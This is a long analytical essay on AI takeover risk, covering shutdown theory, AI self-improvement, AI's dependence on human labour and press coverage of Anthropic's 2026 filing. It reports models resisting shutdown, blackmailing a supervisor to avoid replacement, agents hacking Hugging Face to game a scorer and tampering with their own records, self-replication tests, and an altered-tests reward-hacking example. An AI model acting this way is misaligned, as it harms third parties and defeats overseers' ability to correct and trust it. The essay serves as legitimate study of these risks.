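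Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks that treating every untested goal as equally likely badly underestimates what systems learn. A person who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal one, because she has learned what theft is. Language models also learn general concepts, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, a model that has learned to honour requests to stop will probably honour some that differ from its training examples. The objection succeeds against the assumption of equal likelihood, but it doesn't show that models always generalise as their developers hope.

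Another theorem, by Elliott Thornley, concerns an agent with a shutdown button. Under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better if it stays on will reliably try to stop people from pressing the button, and one that expects to do better switched off will try to press it.

Thorstad replies with a story about his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog prefers to eat the thing until he asks it to stop. A request to shut down could similarly change an AI's choice, if the system gives some weight to what people want. An urgent request from engineers is also evidence that they have noticed a danger the system has missed, so even a system with other priorities might do better by stopping.

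This works only if the system cares about human wishes or about the harm people are warning it about. A system indifferent to both would learn only that somebody was about to press the button. Thorstad recognises this. He writes that his dog doesn't always do what he wants, "but he will not eat me", and says that proponents of the takeover argument need to defend the claim that an AI would be this indifferent, which is much stronger than the claim that it would be imperfect.

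Developers might also train systems not to care how long they run. Carissa Cullen and colleagues did this with agents that collect coins in small grid games, where pressing a button makes the game longer. An ordinary agent would press the button whenever doing so would get it more coins. The trained agents choose at random between short and long games, then collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they have. Thorstad points out that, because they choose at random, they can miss out on an unlimited number of coins if the longer game offers enough of them. A company would have to decide whether a system that accepts shutdown is worth that loss, and its competitors might decide differently.

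### Would an AI want to build its own successor?

An AI that improved itself would risk creating a successor that doesn't share its goals, just as human developers risk creating an AI that doesn't share theirs. The law professor Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that this risk gives the AI a strong motive not to improve itself.

An AI wouldn't solve the problem by copying its own training objective into its successor. If the objective rewards a system for the paperclips it makes itself, the successor would compete with the AI for steel. A system may also learn to pursue something other than its training objective. In one experiment, developers rewarded an AI for opening chests that each needed a key. There were always more chests than keys, so it learned to collect every key it could. When developers moved it to a place with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting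 keys it didn't need. A successor trained on the same objective might learn yet another goal, and an AI can't read its own goals from its weights any more easily than people can.

Salib also considers safer kinds of self-improvement. A system could run exact copies of itself, but the copies would compete if each one's goals referred to itself, and a large group might behave in ways that no member intended. It could move to faster hardware, but that might mean building a chip factory, which people would probably notice.

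What a system does therefore depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve AI, to see the risk in doing so, and to align the result with its own goals. The table lists Salib's six possible orders and the danger each would pose to people, leaving aside how likely each order is.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Danger, according to Salib |
|---|---|---|
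| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves itself, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves itself without stopping | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
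| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib's rating looks wrong for a system that first sees the risk, then learns to align a successor, and then learns to improve AI. Once it can improve AI, it has no reason to wait, so it should be as dangerous as the other two systems that learn alignment before improvement. Salib himself groups it with them later in the paper.

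Salib thinks AI systems will most likely become able to see the risk of improving AI first, then to improve it, and then to align the result. Seeing the risk only requires understanding that a stronger system could have conflicting goals. Improving AI also requires expert knowledge of machine learning. Alignment should be harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a powerful system than to build one with exactly the right goals. People fit this pattern, since most can follow the argument, few can advance the technology and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will stall when AI reaches roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment is easier for AI systems than he thinks, that would help them improve themselves, but people would probably solve it soon too.

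One objection is that people understand the risk and are building more capable AI anyway, partly because each company or country expects its rivals to continue. AI systems could face the same pressure, but Salib suggests that they might resist it more easily because there may be only a few systems capable of improving AI, they could show each other their code, and exact copies can often predict what each other will do.

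But code is useful here only if the other system can infer its author's goals from it. A system that could infer a rival's goals this way could probably also infer its own successor's, and would then have less reason to hold back. Exact copies avoid this problem, but competing companies' systems aren't copies of each other.

A bigger problem is that companies decide whether to build the next model. If one system refused to help, its developers could retrain it, switch to another, or use narrower tools with no understanding of their own situation. Salib accepts that people might push AI to superhuman levels themselves. He speculates that AI systems might save humanity by secretly sabotaging the research. But a system that deceives its developers to stop their work has already escaped their control, whatever its reasons.

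So far, companies are getting the help they ask for. Chan and colleagues report that Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, and much of that code is used to build its successors. According to Salib, GPT-4 could already explain in 2024 why stronger AI is a danger to existing AI systems. Perhaps today's models have no lasting goals that a successor would threaten, or don't connect those goals with their work. If they have no such goals, they lack the reason Salib gives for refusing to help, but the main reason to expect them to seize power also disappears. His argument is a good reply to the story of an AI that secretly improves itself to serve its own ends, but it gives little reassurance when a company orders the improvement.

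### Experiments with shutdown and blackmail

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems. A model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, it learned that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. The team counted a model as resisting if it still answered further problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

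The models had not been told that accepting shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, so their resistance may not have been self-preservation. When the team told them to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time when told to accept shutdown even if this interrupted its work, and 2% when told that this instruction took priority over any other.

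Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then clarified the strengthened instructions for three leading models, explaining that complying meant going on to request the next problem. The resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they told the models that the purpose of the shutdown was to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A system trying to survive should resist more on learning this, so the result suggests that the models had mostly been trying to finish an assignment with confusing instructions.

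Grok 4's behavior is harder to explain away, because it ignored instructions that most people would find clear. Still, it was one model out of thirteen, on one task where nothing was at stake. Thorstad seems right to conclude that the tests show some shutdown resistance in some situations, but are weak evidence about what an AI would do if its actions were leading to catastrophe. The tests do suggest that shutdown instructions should be explicit, and that developers should test whether each new model follows them.

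Anthropic's study of what it calls agentic misalignment is more worrying, because the models harmed somebody on purpose. Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email. From the messages, it could work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. In 96% of runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so equally often. The team tested sixteen models from several companies.

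The researchers designed the story so that blackmail was almost the only way for the model to prevent the shutdown, so these rates don't measure how often it would happen in an ordinary office. The models may also have recognised the setting as artificial. In another version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 7% of those where it said it was being tested. The model may behave better when it suspects a test, which would make safety tests less reliable. Even so, the study shows that a model can choose a harmful way to avoid shutdown without anyone suggesting it.

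Both experiments used models from 2025. The most revealing evidence about the models of 2026 comes from an accident.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a series of cybersecurity tests that each was supposed to complete alone. Instead, the agents communicated through an unapproved channel and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also obtained private information and, as Chan and colleagues report, tried to tamper with the records of their own work. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

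The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. This makes the report easier to assess than METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic.

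METR traced the agents' apparent motive to the tests. According to noze, the agents wanted to understand how the program that scored their answers worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), Redwood's summary of the report, adds that they found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheating. On this account, they broke into another company for a test score, not to free themselves or gain power over people.

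The incident is strong evidence of independence in operation. Hundreds of agents acted for days without approval, outside their assigned task and against an organisation unconnected to it. Their cooperation also weakens the hope that many separate agents would keep each other in check. However, in a passage quoted in LessWrong's discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. Unclear instructions are therefore a less convincing excuse here than in the shutdown tests.

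It is much less clear whether the agents had independent goals. OpenAI had given them tests to pass, and a system that learns from scores may come to pursue the score instead of doing the work it is supposed to measure. Such a system is misaligned, but its goal still comes from the task its developers set, unlike the lasting drive for knowledge and influence that Agent-4 develops in *AI 2027*. Secrecy, cooperation and access to other people's computers were useful for getting a high score. This is a modest form of instrumental convergence, and it was harmful even though the apparent goal was small.

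It also shows why the goals matter. Agents whose only goal is a good score have little reason to continue once they are sure of getting it, and developers could remove much of the temptation by making the scoring harder to cheat. Agents with larger and more lasting aims would have reason to hide, wait and try again. The investigators can't fully distinguish between these two kinds of goal, because they had to infer motives from what the agents wrote and did. noze reports that about 7% of the transcripts METR examined were fakes, so the agents' own records should be read cautiously.

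METR has since called for deeper investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants them to examine, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. Calling it the last is speculation, but the worry behind it is reasonable, because these agents left enough evidence for people to reconstruct what they had done, and more capable ones might not.

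## Whether an AI could exist without human labour

The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted for days without approval, but people kept them running throughout. Power station staff generated their electricity, and technicians looked after the servers. Every AI system still depends heavily on human labour for its power and hardware. The dispute is about how a system might stop needing that labour, and how much control that need gives people until then.

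### What a frontier system needs

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, first in early November. The site's computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the whole city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is second with 946 megawatts, although another Epoch AI page ranks it first with 1,246. About one in five of these estimates is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order is unreliable.

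The 99 data centre sites that Epoch AI covers have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Almost a quarter of that is for cooling and other overheads. People supply everything these sites need, either directly or by building and repairing the machines that supply it.

| Need | Who supplies it now | What happens if they stop |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Staff at power stations and grid companies, and the workers who provide their fuel | The servers stop once backup power runs out |
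| Cooling | Technicians who maintain pumps, fans and chillers | The chips overheat and switch off |
| Repair | Data centre technicians | Capacity shrinks as parts fail |
| Chips and memory | Engineers and factory workers, many of them in Taiwan and South Korea | The system can't grow or replace failed chips |
| Chip-making machines | Engineers at companies such as ASML in the Netherlands, and their suppliers | Chip factories can't expand |
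| Money | Investors and paying customers | The owner can't pay for the rest |
| Legal standing | The company that owns or rents the hardware | Nobody can sign contracts or ask a court to protect the servers |

An AI would need much less to keep running than to grow. It would need constant electricity and cooling, but chips wear out slowly. If one in twenty of the working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after thirteen years.

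Expanding computing capacity requires the whole chip industry. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin for 2028 with more than twice New Carlisle's current power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts New Carlisle's capital cost so far at $39.3 billion.

Money can't buy this growth immediately, because the factories are full. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, is currently in the shortest supply, and demand for it is about twice what is available. Samsung has already sold all the HBM4, its latest type, that it will make in 2027, and it expects the shortage to worsen that year and continue into 2028, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). SK Hynix expects shortages until 2030, according to Ganglani's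 *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026).

Memory manufacturers are expanding, but one new $13 billion SK Hynix plant won't open until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) describes how other industries are also running short of memory. An AI system with unlimited money could outbid other customers, but it would still have to wait for people to build the factories.

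### Software, chip design and chip production

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. In the first, AI writes better software, which makes it better at writing software. In the second, AI designs better chips, and models running on those chips design even better ones. In the third, robots build more chip factories, whose chips run more and better AI, which designs better robots.

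| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Work that people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About three months to train a new model | Chip research and all physical work |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers, chipmakers and the companies that equip them | Many months to adapt factories and produce enough new chips | All physical work |
| Chip production | Mining, transport, and building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | None in making chips |

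The delays are averages over very different jobs. A factory, for example, can start making a newly designed chip within weeks, but the design matters little until many of the chips have been made. Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many new chips as there are existing ones would take about a year at recent rates, though a company could have enough for one large training run sooner. They expect all the delays to shrink as AI gets better at the work.

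The software loop has the most room for improvement. One rough estimate is that better software could raise effective computing power about a trillionfold before reaching physical limits. Effective computing power counts a more efficient program as if it were extra hardware. Better chips could multiply it by a further million, and making more chips could multiply it by another 100,000 using energy captured on Earth.

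Yet the first two loops would not free AI from human labour, however far they went. They replace people who work at screens, but not miners, builders, electricians or factory technicians. An AI might design a perfect cooling pump and still need somebody to install it. Only the third loop replaces physical work, and its robots would have to be able to make more robots as well as chips. A fully automated chip industry could still rely on people to run power stations, but robots that could mine ore, build a chip factory and keep it running could probably learn to do that too.

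Davidson and colleagues think the third loop is the most likely to accelerate, because twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, and output more than doubles if the robots also improve their own design. Scarce raw materials could slow this, but in the past innovation has more than made up for such shortages.

How long this would take depends on how quickly the robots and factories could double. A 100,000-fold increase is about seventeen doublings, which would take seventeen years at one a year, or less than a year and a half at one a month. Davidson and colleagues point out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days, brains included, so physics doesn't rule out very fast copying of something that computes. They concede that chips able to run any program might take longer to make than a fly's brain. The comparison also doesn't show how soon anyone could build a machine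 that copies itself.

They expect AI to take over chip production last. Physical experiments give slower feedback than software tests, and much of the expertise in chip research passes from master to apprentice at companies outside the AI industry, which makes it hard to collect as training data. Chip production shares these problems and also requires a huge range of physical jobs. In March 2025 they called robotics a relatively slow area of AI. Robots doing these jobs would also need memory chips, and Root.cz reports that SK Hynix already expects robots and self-driving vehicles to add to demand.

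AI could therefore well become superhuman at research long before it can maintain its own hardware. Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios. In the first, the software loop is too weak to accelerate progress by itself, so an explosion begins slowly and needs factories from the start. In the second, the loop produces a quick thousandfold gain and then fades, and further progress depends on better and more plentiful chips. In both cases, AI would become far superior to people only after a long industrial expansion, which would need human workers at first. In the third, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI then finds much faster ways to build factories. People would have the least time in that case to act while AI still needs their labour.

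The loops also affect which people the AI would need. A software explosion would depend mainly on whoever owned the existing chips and the best algorithms, perhaps one American company. If progress required better chips, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would also have a say. If it required many more factories, so would countries that can build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

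### Whether models can copy themselves

A system might try to escape human control without replacing human labour, by copying itself to computers that its developers don't control. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the abilities this would require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of its 20 self-replication tests, which deal with obtaining a model's weights and computing power, and setting up a copy that keeps running. Success rates rose from less than 5% for the best model from early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by the summer of 2025.

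AISI nevertheless thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tests are simplified, and the models did better at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at setting up a copy and keeping it running. In reality, a system would have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had, say, an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. A model that is good at one stage is probably good at the others, so the figure could be higher, but the risk of detection would lower it. AISI had also seen no evidence of models trying to copy themselves without being told to.

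*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) describes newer tests in which models had to break into a vulnerable computer and set up a working copy of themselves there. Claude Opus 4 succeeded 6% of the time, and Opus 4.6, released within a year, succeeded 81% of the time. OpenAI's models improved from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4. A much smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself across four computers in succession after a single prompt.

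These figures aren't comparable with AISI's because the tasks differ. They do show that setting up a working copy, a weak point in 2025, is no longer much of an obstacle when the target is easy to break into. But they aren't evidence that a model could hide from people looking for it, or that it would try to escape unprompted. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, October 2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

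A system that escaped human control would still depend on people for material support. The escaped copy would run on chips that people had made, in a building that people kept cool and supplied with power. It would be like rats in a city, which live off human food and buildings without taking orders from anyone. It would depend on many people who didn't know they were supporting it, so no one of them could easily cut it off.

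But an escaped copy would struggle to improve itself, because training a better model takes far more hardware than running a finished one. A few stolen servers could not do the work of the New Carlisle data centre, and if the copy took over enough chips to train a rival to the leading models, it would be hard to overlook. To improve much further, it would probably need a company or government to cooperate.

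### Does dependence mean obedience?

Some people find an AI's dependence on human labour reassuring. They argue that if people can withhold electricity, repairs and new chips, they can set conditions that an AI would have to accept if it wanted to survive. Butler expected the machines' dependence to make them treat us kindly. Others reply that people supply many organisations they don't control, and that an AI could pay people, persuade them, or find others to protect it from those who refused.

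A company whose owner depends on its workers is a good test of both views. A woman who owns a glass factory but can't operate the furnaces would have to stop production the day all 200 of her workers walked out. They still normally do what she asks, because she pays them, she could replace any one of them, and a strike would cost them their wages. When they do strike, they may win better pay or shorter hours, but they hardly ever win control of the factory.

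So the workers do have leverage, but they can use it only if they want something different from what the owner wants, act together, and can hold out longer than she can. The people who keep AI running would find this difficult. They work for many companies in many countries, and business is good. Samsung's operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was almost nine times what it had been a year earlier, according to CNews. A misaligned system that behaved well would give these workers no reason to stop. If hospitals and banks ran on the same data centres, a strike would also hurt the strikers.

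Paying people would be easy for a system that controlled a company's accounts. If New Carlisle employed 1,000 people at $200,000 a year, their annual wages would be about 0.5% of what the site cost to build. AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that let AI agents carry out financial tasks, and found that new ones increasingly allow agents to transfer assets or trade by themselves. For now, though, agents do this with other people's money, and the owners can revoke their access.

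The evidence on persuasion is mixed. AISI found that larger models are better at changing people's political views, and that training a small model to persuade can make it as effective as a much larger one. But changing somebody's opinion in a conversation is much easier than getting them to take a serious risk. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that in July 2026 an agent in one of the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to deceive a real software maintainer into accepting harmful code, and the maintainer refused. One refusal is weak evidence of what a more capable system could achieve, or of what happens when it can approach thousands of people.

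Some people might protect an AI because they were attached to it. A third of the people in AISI's British survey had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year. When one companion chatbot service failed, posts in an online forum for its users rose to more than 30 times the normal rate, and many described symptoms like withdrawal. But someone upset at losing a chatbot for an afternoon would not necessarily defend a data centre against the police. A government that relied on AI for its army or its tax revenue would be a much stronger protector.

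Unlike the factory owner, an AI owns no property. She can call the police if her workers seize the building, and the courts will recognise it as hers. The company that owns an AI's servers can have them disconnected without organising a strike, and a government can order it to do so. This is the best argument for the reassuring side, because it requires only a few people with the right authority and a reason to act. It is also a reason to keep AI systems from acquiring property or legal rights. The argument fails, however, if the AI has persuaded those people or if they profit from leaving it on.

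On balance, the second side is right that dependence doesn't guarantee obedience. But it does give a rational AI a strong reason not to kill the people it needs, which is why the AI in *AI 2027* waits until it has a robot economy before it attacks. That reason protects only the workers the AI needs. A retired teacher, for example, has no labour to withhold from a data centre, so she would have to rely on those workers to bargain for her.

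Automation would also change this leverage unevenly. If robots did 99% of the work, the people who did the remaining 1% could still stop everything, just as a few air traffic controllers can ground an airline. But an AI would need to pay, persuade or threaten far fewer people. People would lose this leverage once robots could do every essential job.

People should at least be able to see in advance if AI is becoming independent of human labour, because the mines, power stations and chip factories it would need are large and take years to build. A model's goals are harder to see because they are hidden in its weights. Epoch AI can already follow the construction of data centres in satellite images, and a government could send inspectors to find out how far robots had replaced people in the supply chain.

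## Common misunderstandings in popular accounts

Most people learn about self-improving AI from films, headlines and lists of myths, where the same few misunderstandings keep coming up. Some are alarming and others are reassuring, and nearly all contain some truth.

Pages that debunk myths about AI can contain errors too. *Superintelligence is coming soon*, from the website AI Myths, correctly states that passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a tester that it is human, would not show human-level intelligence. Designers could build a system that was good at fooling testers and little else. But the page also states that we only have narrow AI, made for one task and typically useless for any other. This is true of chess programs but not of today's language models.

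The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Aguirre heads, published a better-known list about a decade ago. In it, the institute dismissed the worry that superintelligence is just years away and said it was at least decades away. That was a reasonable guess at the time, but nobody can rule out a shorter wait so confidently now.

### "It would have to become conscious first"

AI Myths quotes an article whose author wonders whether AI "will ever become fully conscious like humans", as if consciousness determined how far AI can develop. Readers could easily get the same idea from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, about the registration statement that Anthropic published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The summary under the headline warns that Claude "could develop AI sentience, resist shutdown and display blackmail-like behaviour".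 Someone reading quickly could take this to mean that Claude would first become conscious and then fight to survive.

The warning about blackmail doesn't depend on whether the models are sentient, and according to the rest of the article, Anthropic treated the two as separate matters. It asked whether its models are or could become sentient, did not claim that they are, and discussed the question mostly as a business risk. For instance, governments might restrict how Anthropic uses Claude if people came to see Claude's work as "digital slavery".

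A system does not need to be conscious to pursue a goal or cause harm. A chess program reliably pursues a win without, as far as anyone can tell, feeling anything. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for days towards a higher test score, and the harm to the company was the same whether or not they experienced anything. A computer worm can bring a hospital to a halt without any feelings. Consciousness does not make something dangerous either, since cows are almost certainly conscious and pose no threat to civilisation.

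To judge whether an AI system is dangerous, we need to know what it can do and what it tends to do, and researchers can study both without knowing whether it is conscious. Consciousness would matter a great deal for how we ought to treat AI systems. It could also affect control indirectly, because people who believed a model could suffer might object to deleting it.

### "It will hate us", or "it will be too wise to harm us"

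Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* begins with two films. In *The Matrix*, programs cage humans, and in *The Terminator*, the computer system Skynet sends cyborgs to hunt the last survivors. These machines behave like human enemies, which makes for a better film than a system that harms people while pursuing some other goal.

Researchers can explain the harmful behaviour they have seen so far without assuming that AI systems hate people. When Claude threatened to expose a supervisor's affair in Anthropic's experiment, the threat was a way to prevent its shutdown.

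The fear of malicious AI is partly justified. Language models learn from human writing, which includes plenty of spite and many stories about rebellious machines, so a model can produce convincing hostility. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in February 2023. It could only talk, but an agent that acted out the same role with access to a company's email could do real damage, whether or not it had any real malice.

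Yudkowsky, now the best-known pessimist, expected in the late 1990s that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and then do it. He later decided that this had been a serious mistake. A machine could understand what people value without sharing those values, just as a confidence trickster may understand her victim's hopes better than his friends do and use that understanding to rob him.

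Greater intelligence makes a system better at pursuing its aims, but whether those aims include our welfare depends on how people trained it. If a system already aims to be useful, intelligence helps it make fewer well-meant mistakes. An intelligent system may also recognize that cooperating with people who can reward or punish it serves its aims, but that gives it no reason to look after people who can do neither.

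### "The danger is robots"

The picture of metal soldiers also comes from *The Terminator*, and references to the film appear in unexpected places. The Russian news article *Skynet уже близко?* ("Is Skynet already close?", 2026) is about a share offering and how fast Anthropic develops its models.

Software can do harm without a body. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors about models gaining access to other organisations' systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. IBTimes UK adds that the filing lists bodily injury and the release of hazardous substances among the possible harms from AI agents. An agent connected to a chemical plant's controls could open a valve. It could also pay a person to do the work or trick them into doing it.

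The reassuring version of the belief is therefore just as mistaken. A robot's clumsiness at folding a towel is no guide to what a model could do to a bank's computers, so it isn't evidence that AI won't threaten anyone for decades.

AI could do great harm without robots, but it would probably need them to outlast humans. The Future of Life Institute's list of myths overcorrects when it answers the robot myth by saying that misaligned intelligence needs no body, only an internet connection. A connection may be enough to steal money or spread lies, but it doesn't replace the people who keep the servers running.

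### "Computers only do what people program them to do"

Ada Lovelace gave the classic statement of the view that machines do only what they are told. In 1843 she wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do whatever "we know how to order it to perform", but could not originate anything. A similar modern claim is that an AI system's misbehaviour comes down to a mistake in its set-up. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a critic's list of complaints about the company, including one about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed "the misconfiguration", rather than misaligned goals, for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

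Lovelace is still right at the lowest level, because a computer running a language model carries out exactly the arithmetic its program specifies. But engineers write only the program, and the arithmetic uses billions of weights that nobody chose individually. An invented example shows how this can produce behaviour that nobody programmed.

Suppose a company trains a model to fix faulty software, and a scoring program awards a point for each attempt that passes its tests. At first, the model tries to repair the fault in 99 of every 100 attempts and succeeds 20% of the time. In the remaining attempt, it alters the tests so that they accept anything, which works 90% of the time. Cheating therefore earns the point 4.5 times as often. If each round of training favors each approach in proportion to how often it earned the point, the ratio of cheating to honest attempts starts at 1 to 99 and grows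 4.5-fold each round. The model cheats in almost half of its attempts after three rounds and in about 81% after four.

Engineers wrote the training program to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent, and it did so without any instruction to cheat. Real training is more complicated than this, and developers look out for cheating, but they cannot stop it until they notice it. According to CBS News, Anthropic warned in its filing that flaws could also carry over from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate".

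Developers are still responsible for the data, scoring and access they choose for a system, and a badly configured test is their fault even if the model also behaved badly. But they only choose how the system is trained, and they have to test it to find out what it learned.

### "It will rewrite its own code overnight"

One real system seems to fit this description. Today Headline's *AI that can modify and improve its own code is here* describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, which the AI researcher Jeff Clune and the Japanese start-up Sakana AI built in 2025. This agent takes a coding test, studies the record of its performance and makes one change to its own program. The new version then takes the test.

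Every version that works goes into an archive, even if it scores lower than its parent, and the agent can start its next change from any archived version. This lets it back out of dead ends. After 80 generations, its score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, another coding test.

This is genuine self-improvement, but the agent rewrote its harness while the model's weights stayed the same. People also built the loop and chose the tests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar distinction in June 2025, while declaring that "the takeoff has started". He called researchers' use of AI to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and wrote that it was not the same as a system updating its own code completely autonomously.

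Explanations of compounding can make self-improvement sound faster than it would be on their own figures. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself* gives the example of an AI that becomes 10% smarter and is then 10% faster at making itself smarter. If the first 10% gain takes a month, the tenth takes about 13 days. All ten together take nearly seven months and make the AI about 2.6 times as "smart", though it is unclear what that would mean. For a dramatic change overnight, the first gain would have to take much less than a month, or each gain would have to be much larger than 10%.

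Financial Express also describes self-improvement as already in practical use because models write so much of their companies' code. But its own definition of self-improvement requires an AI to design, write, test and optimise its successors without significant human help. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* more accurately describes Claude writing much of Anthropic's code while engineers direct and review the work.

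A test result from Anthropic adds to the confusion. HotHardware reports that on Anthropic's recurring test of how much a model can speed up a piece of training code, Claude improved from a threefold speed-up in May 2025 to a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. This progress is remarkable, but it doesn't make Anthropic's research 52 times as fast. The test gives Claude a well-defined problem, and the company says its models are still much weaker at judging which problems are worth solving.

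Building a model also involves jobs that have little to do with code. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of undigitised scientific papers. But people have been bad at predicting which jobs are safe from automation. Designing new algorithms seemed safer than most until AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, began to do it.

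Progress could still become extremely fast. Transformer cites interview research suggesting that automation could make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, and mentions Davidson's more dramatic possibility that capabilities could grow a thousandfold within a year. Capabilities would then double about every five weeks. Governments would struggle to keep up with that pace, but the increase would still take far longer than a single night.

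### "Self-improving AI that escapes control is almost ready"

Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. A sentence in the amended version about how soon AI might dramatically accelerate the company's progress produced headlines in several languages. ENTER.CO's *Anthropic* is a Spanish-language example, and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) links to one from the technology site TechCrunch. The table compares these two headlines and two others with what news reports and Cotra say Anthropic wrote in the filing.

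| Headline or subheading | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| TechCrunch: "Anthropic warns that it's very close to RSI capability, aka self-building AI" | It "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI |
| ENTER.CO, translated: its AI is already close to improving itself | The estimate comes from its expectations about future models more than from its current ones |
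| *Skynet уже близко?*, translated: is Skynet already close? | It does not expect, in the foreseeable future, to let Claude design and build frontier models fully autonomously |
| CBS News: "Self-replicating tech" | Models that help to build later models could pass on their flaws |

The definition in the first row, from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a doubling of the pace of progress. A company could meet it by making a year's worth of progress in six months while people still directed the work. It does not require a model to build its successor alone or to escape human control.

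80,000 Hours reported that Anthropic has since said it has crossed this threshold, so "imminently" was fair. The headlines were wrong to imply that a doubled pace means AI is building itself, or that AI that builds itself is beyond human control, because each claim needs its own evidence.

Reports of the blackmail warning also differ. IBTimes UK says Anthropic was describing advanced future systems, not alleging that Claude behaves like this now. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* relays reports that, according to the filing, some models have already shown "self-preserving" behaviour. Both reports could be accurate if the filing was referring to tests such as Anthropic's blackmail experiment.

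The opposite mistake is to dismiss the filing as boilerplate. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The risk section of this filing took up 93 of its 335 pages. But a long list can contain true warnings, and the one about acceleration is unusually specific. METR's assessment three days later broadly supported that warning. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on the blog thezvi, that the company was downplaying the danger to sound as normal as possible.

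According to ENTER.CO, Anthropic wrote that it had previously failed to identify or appreciate a significant acceleration until after it had happened. This admission deserved more attention than it got. A more accurate headline would have been that Anthropic expected AI to double its pace of development soon and might not notice straight away.

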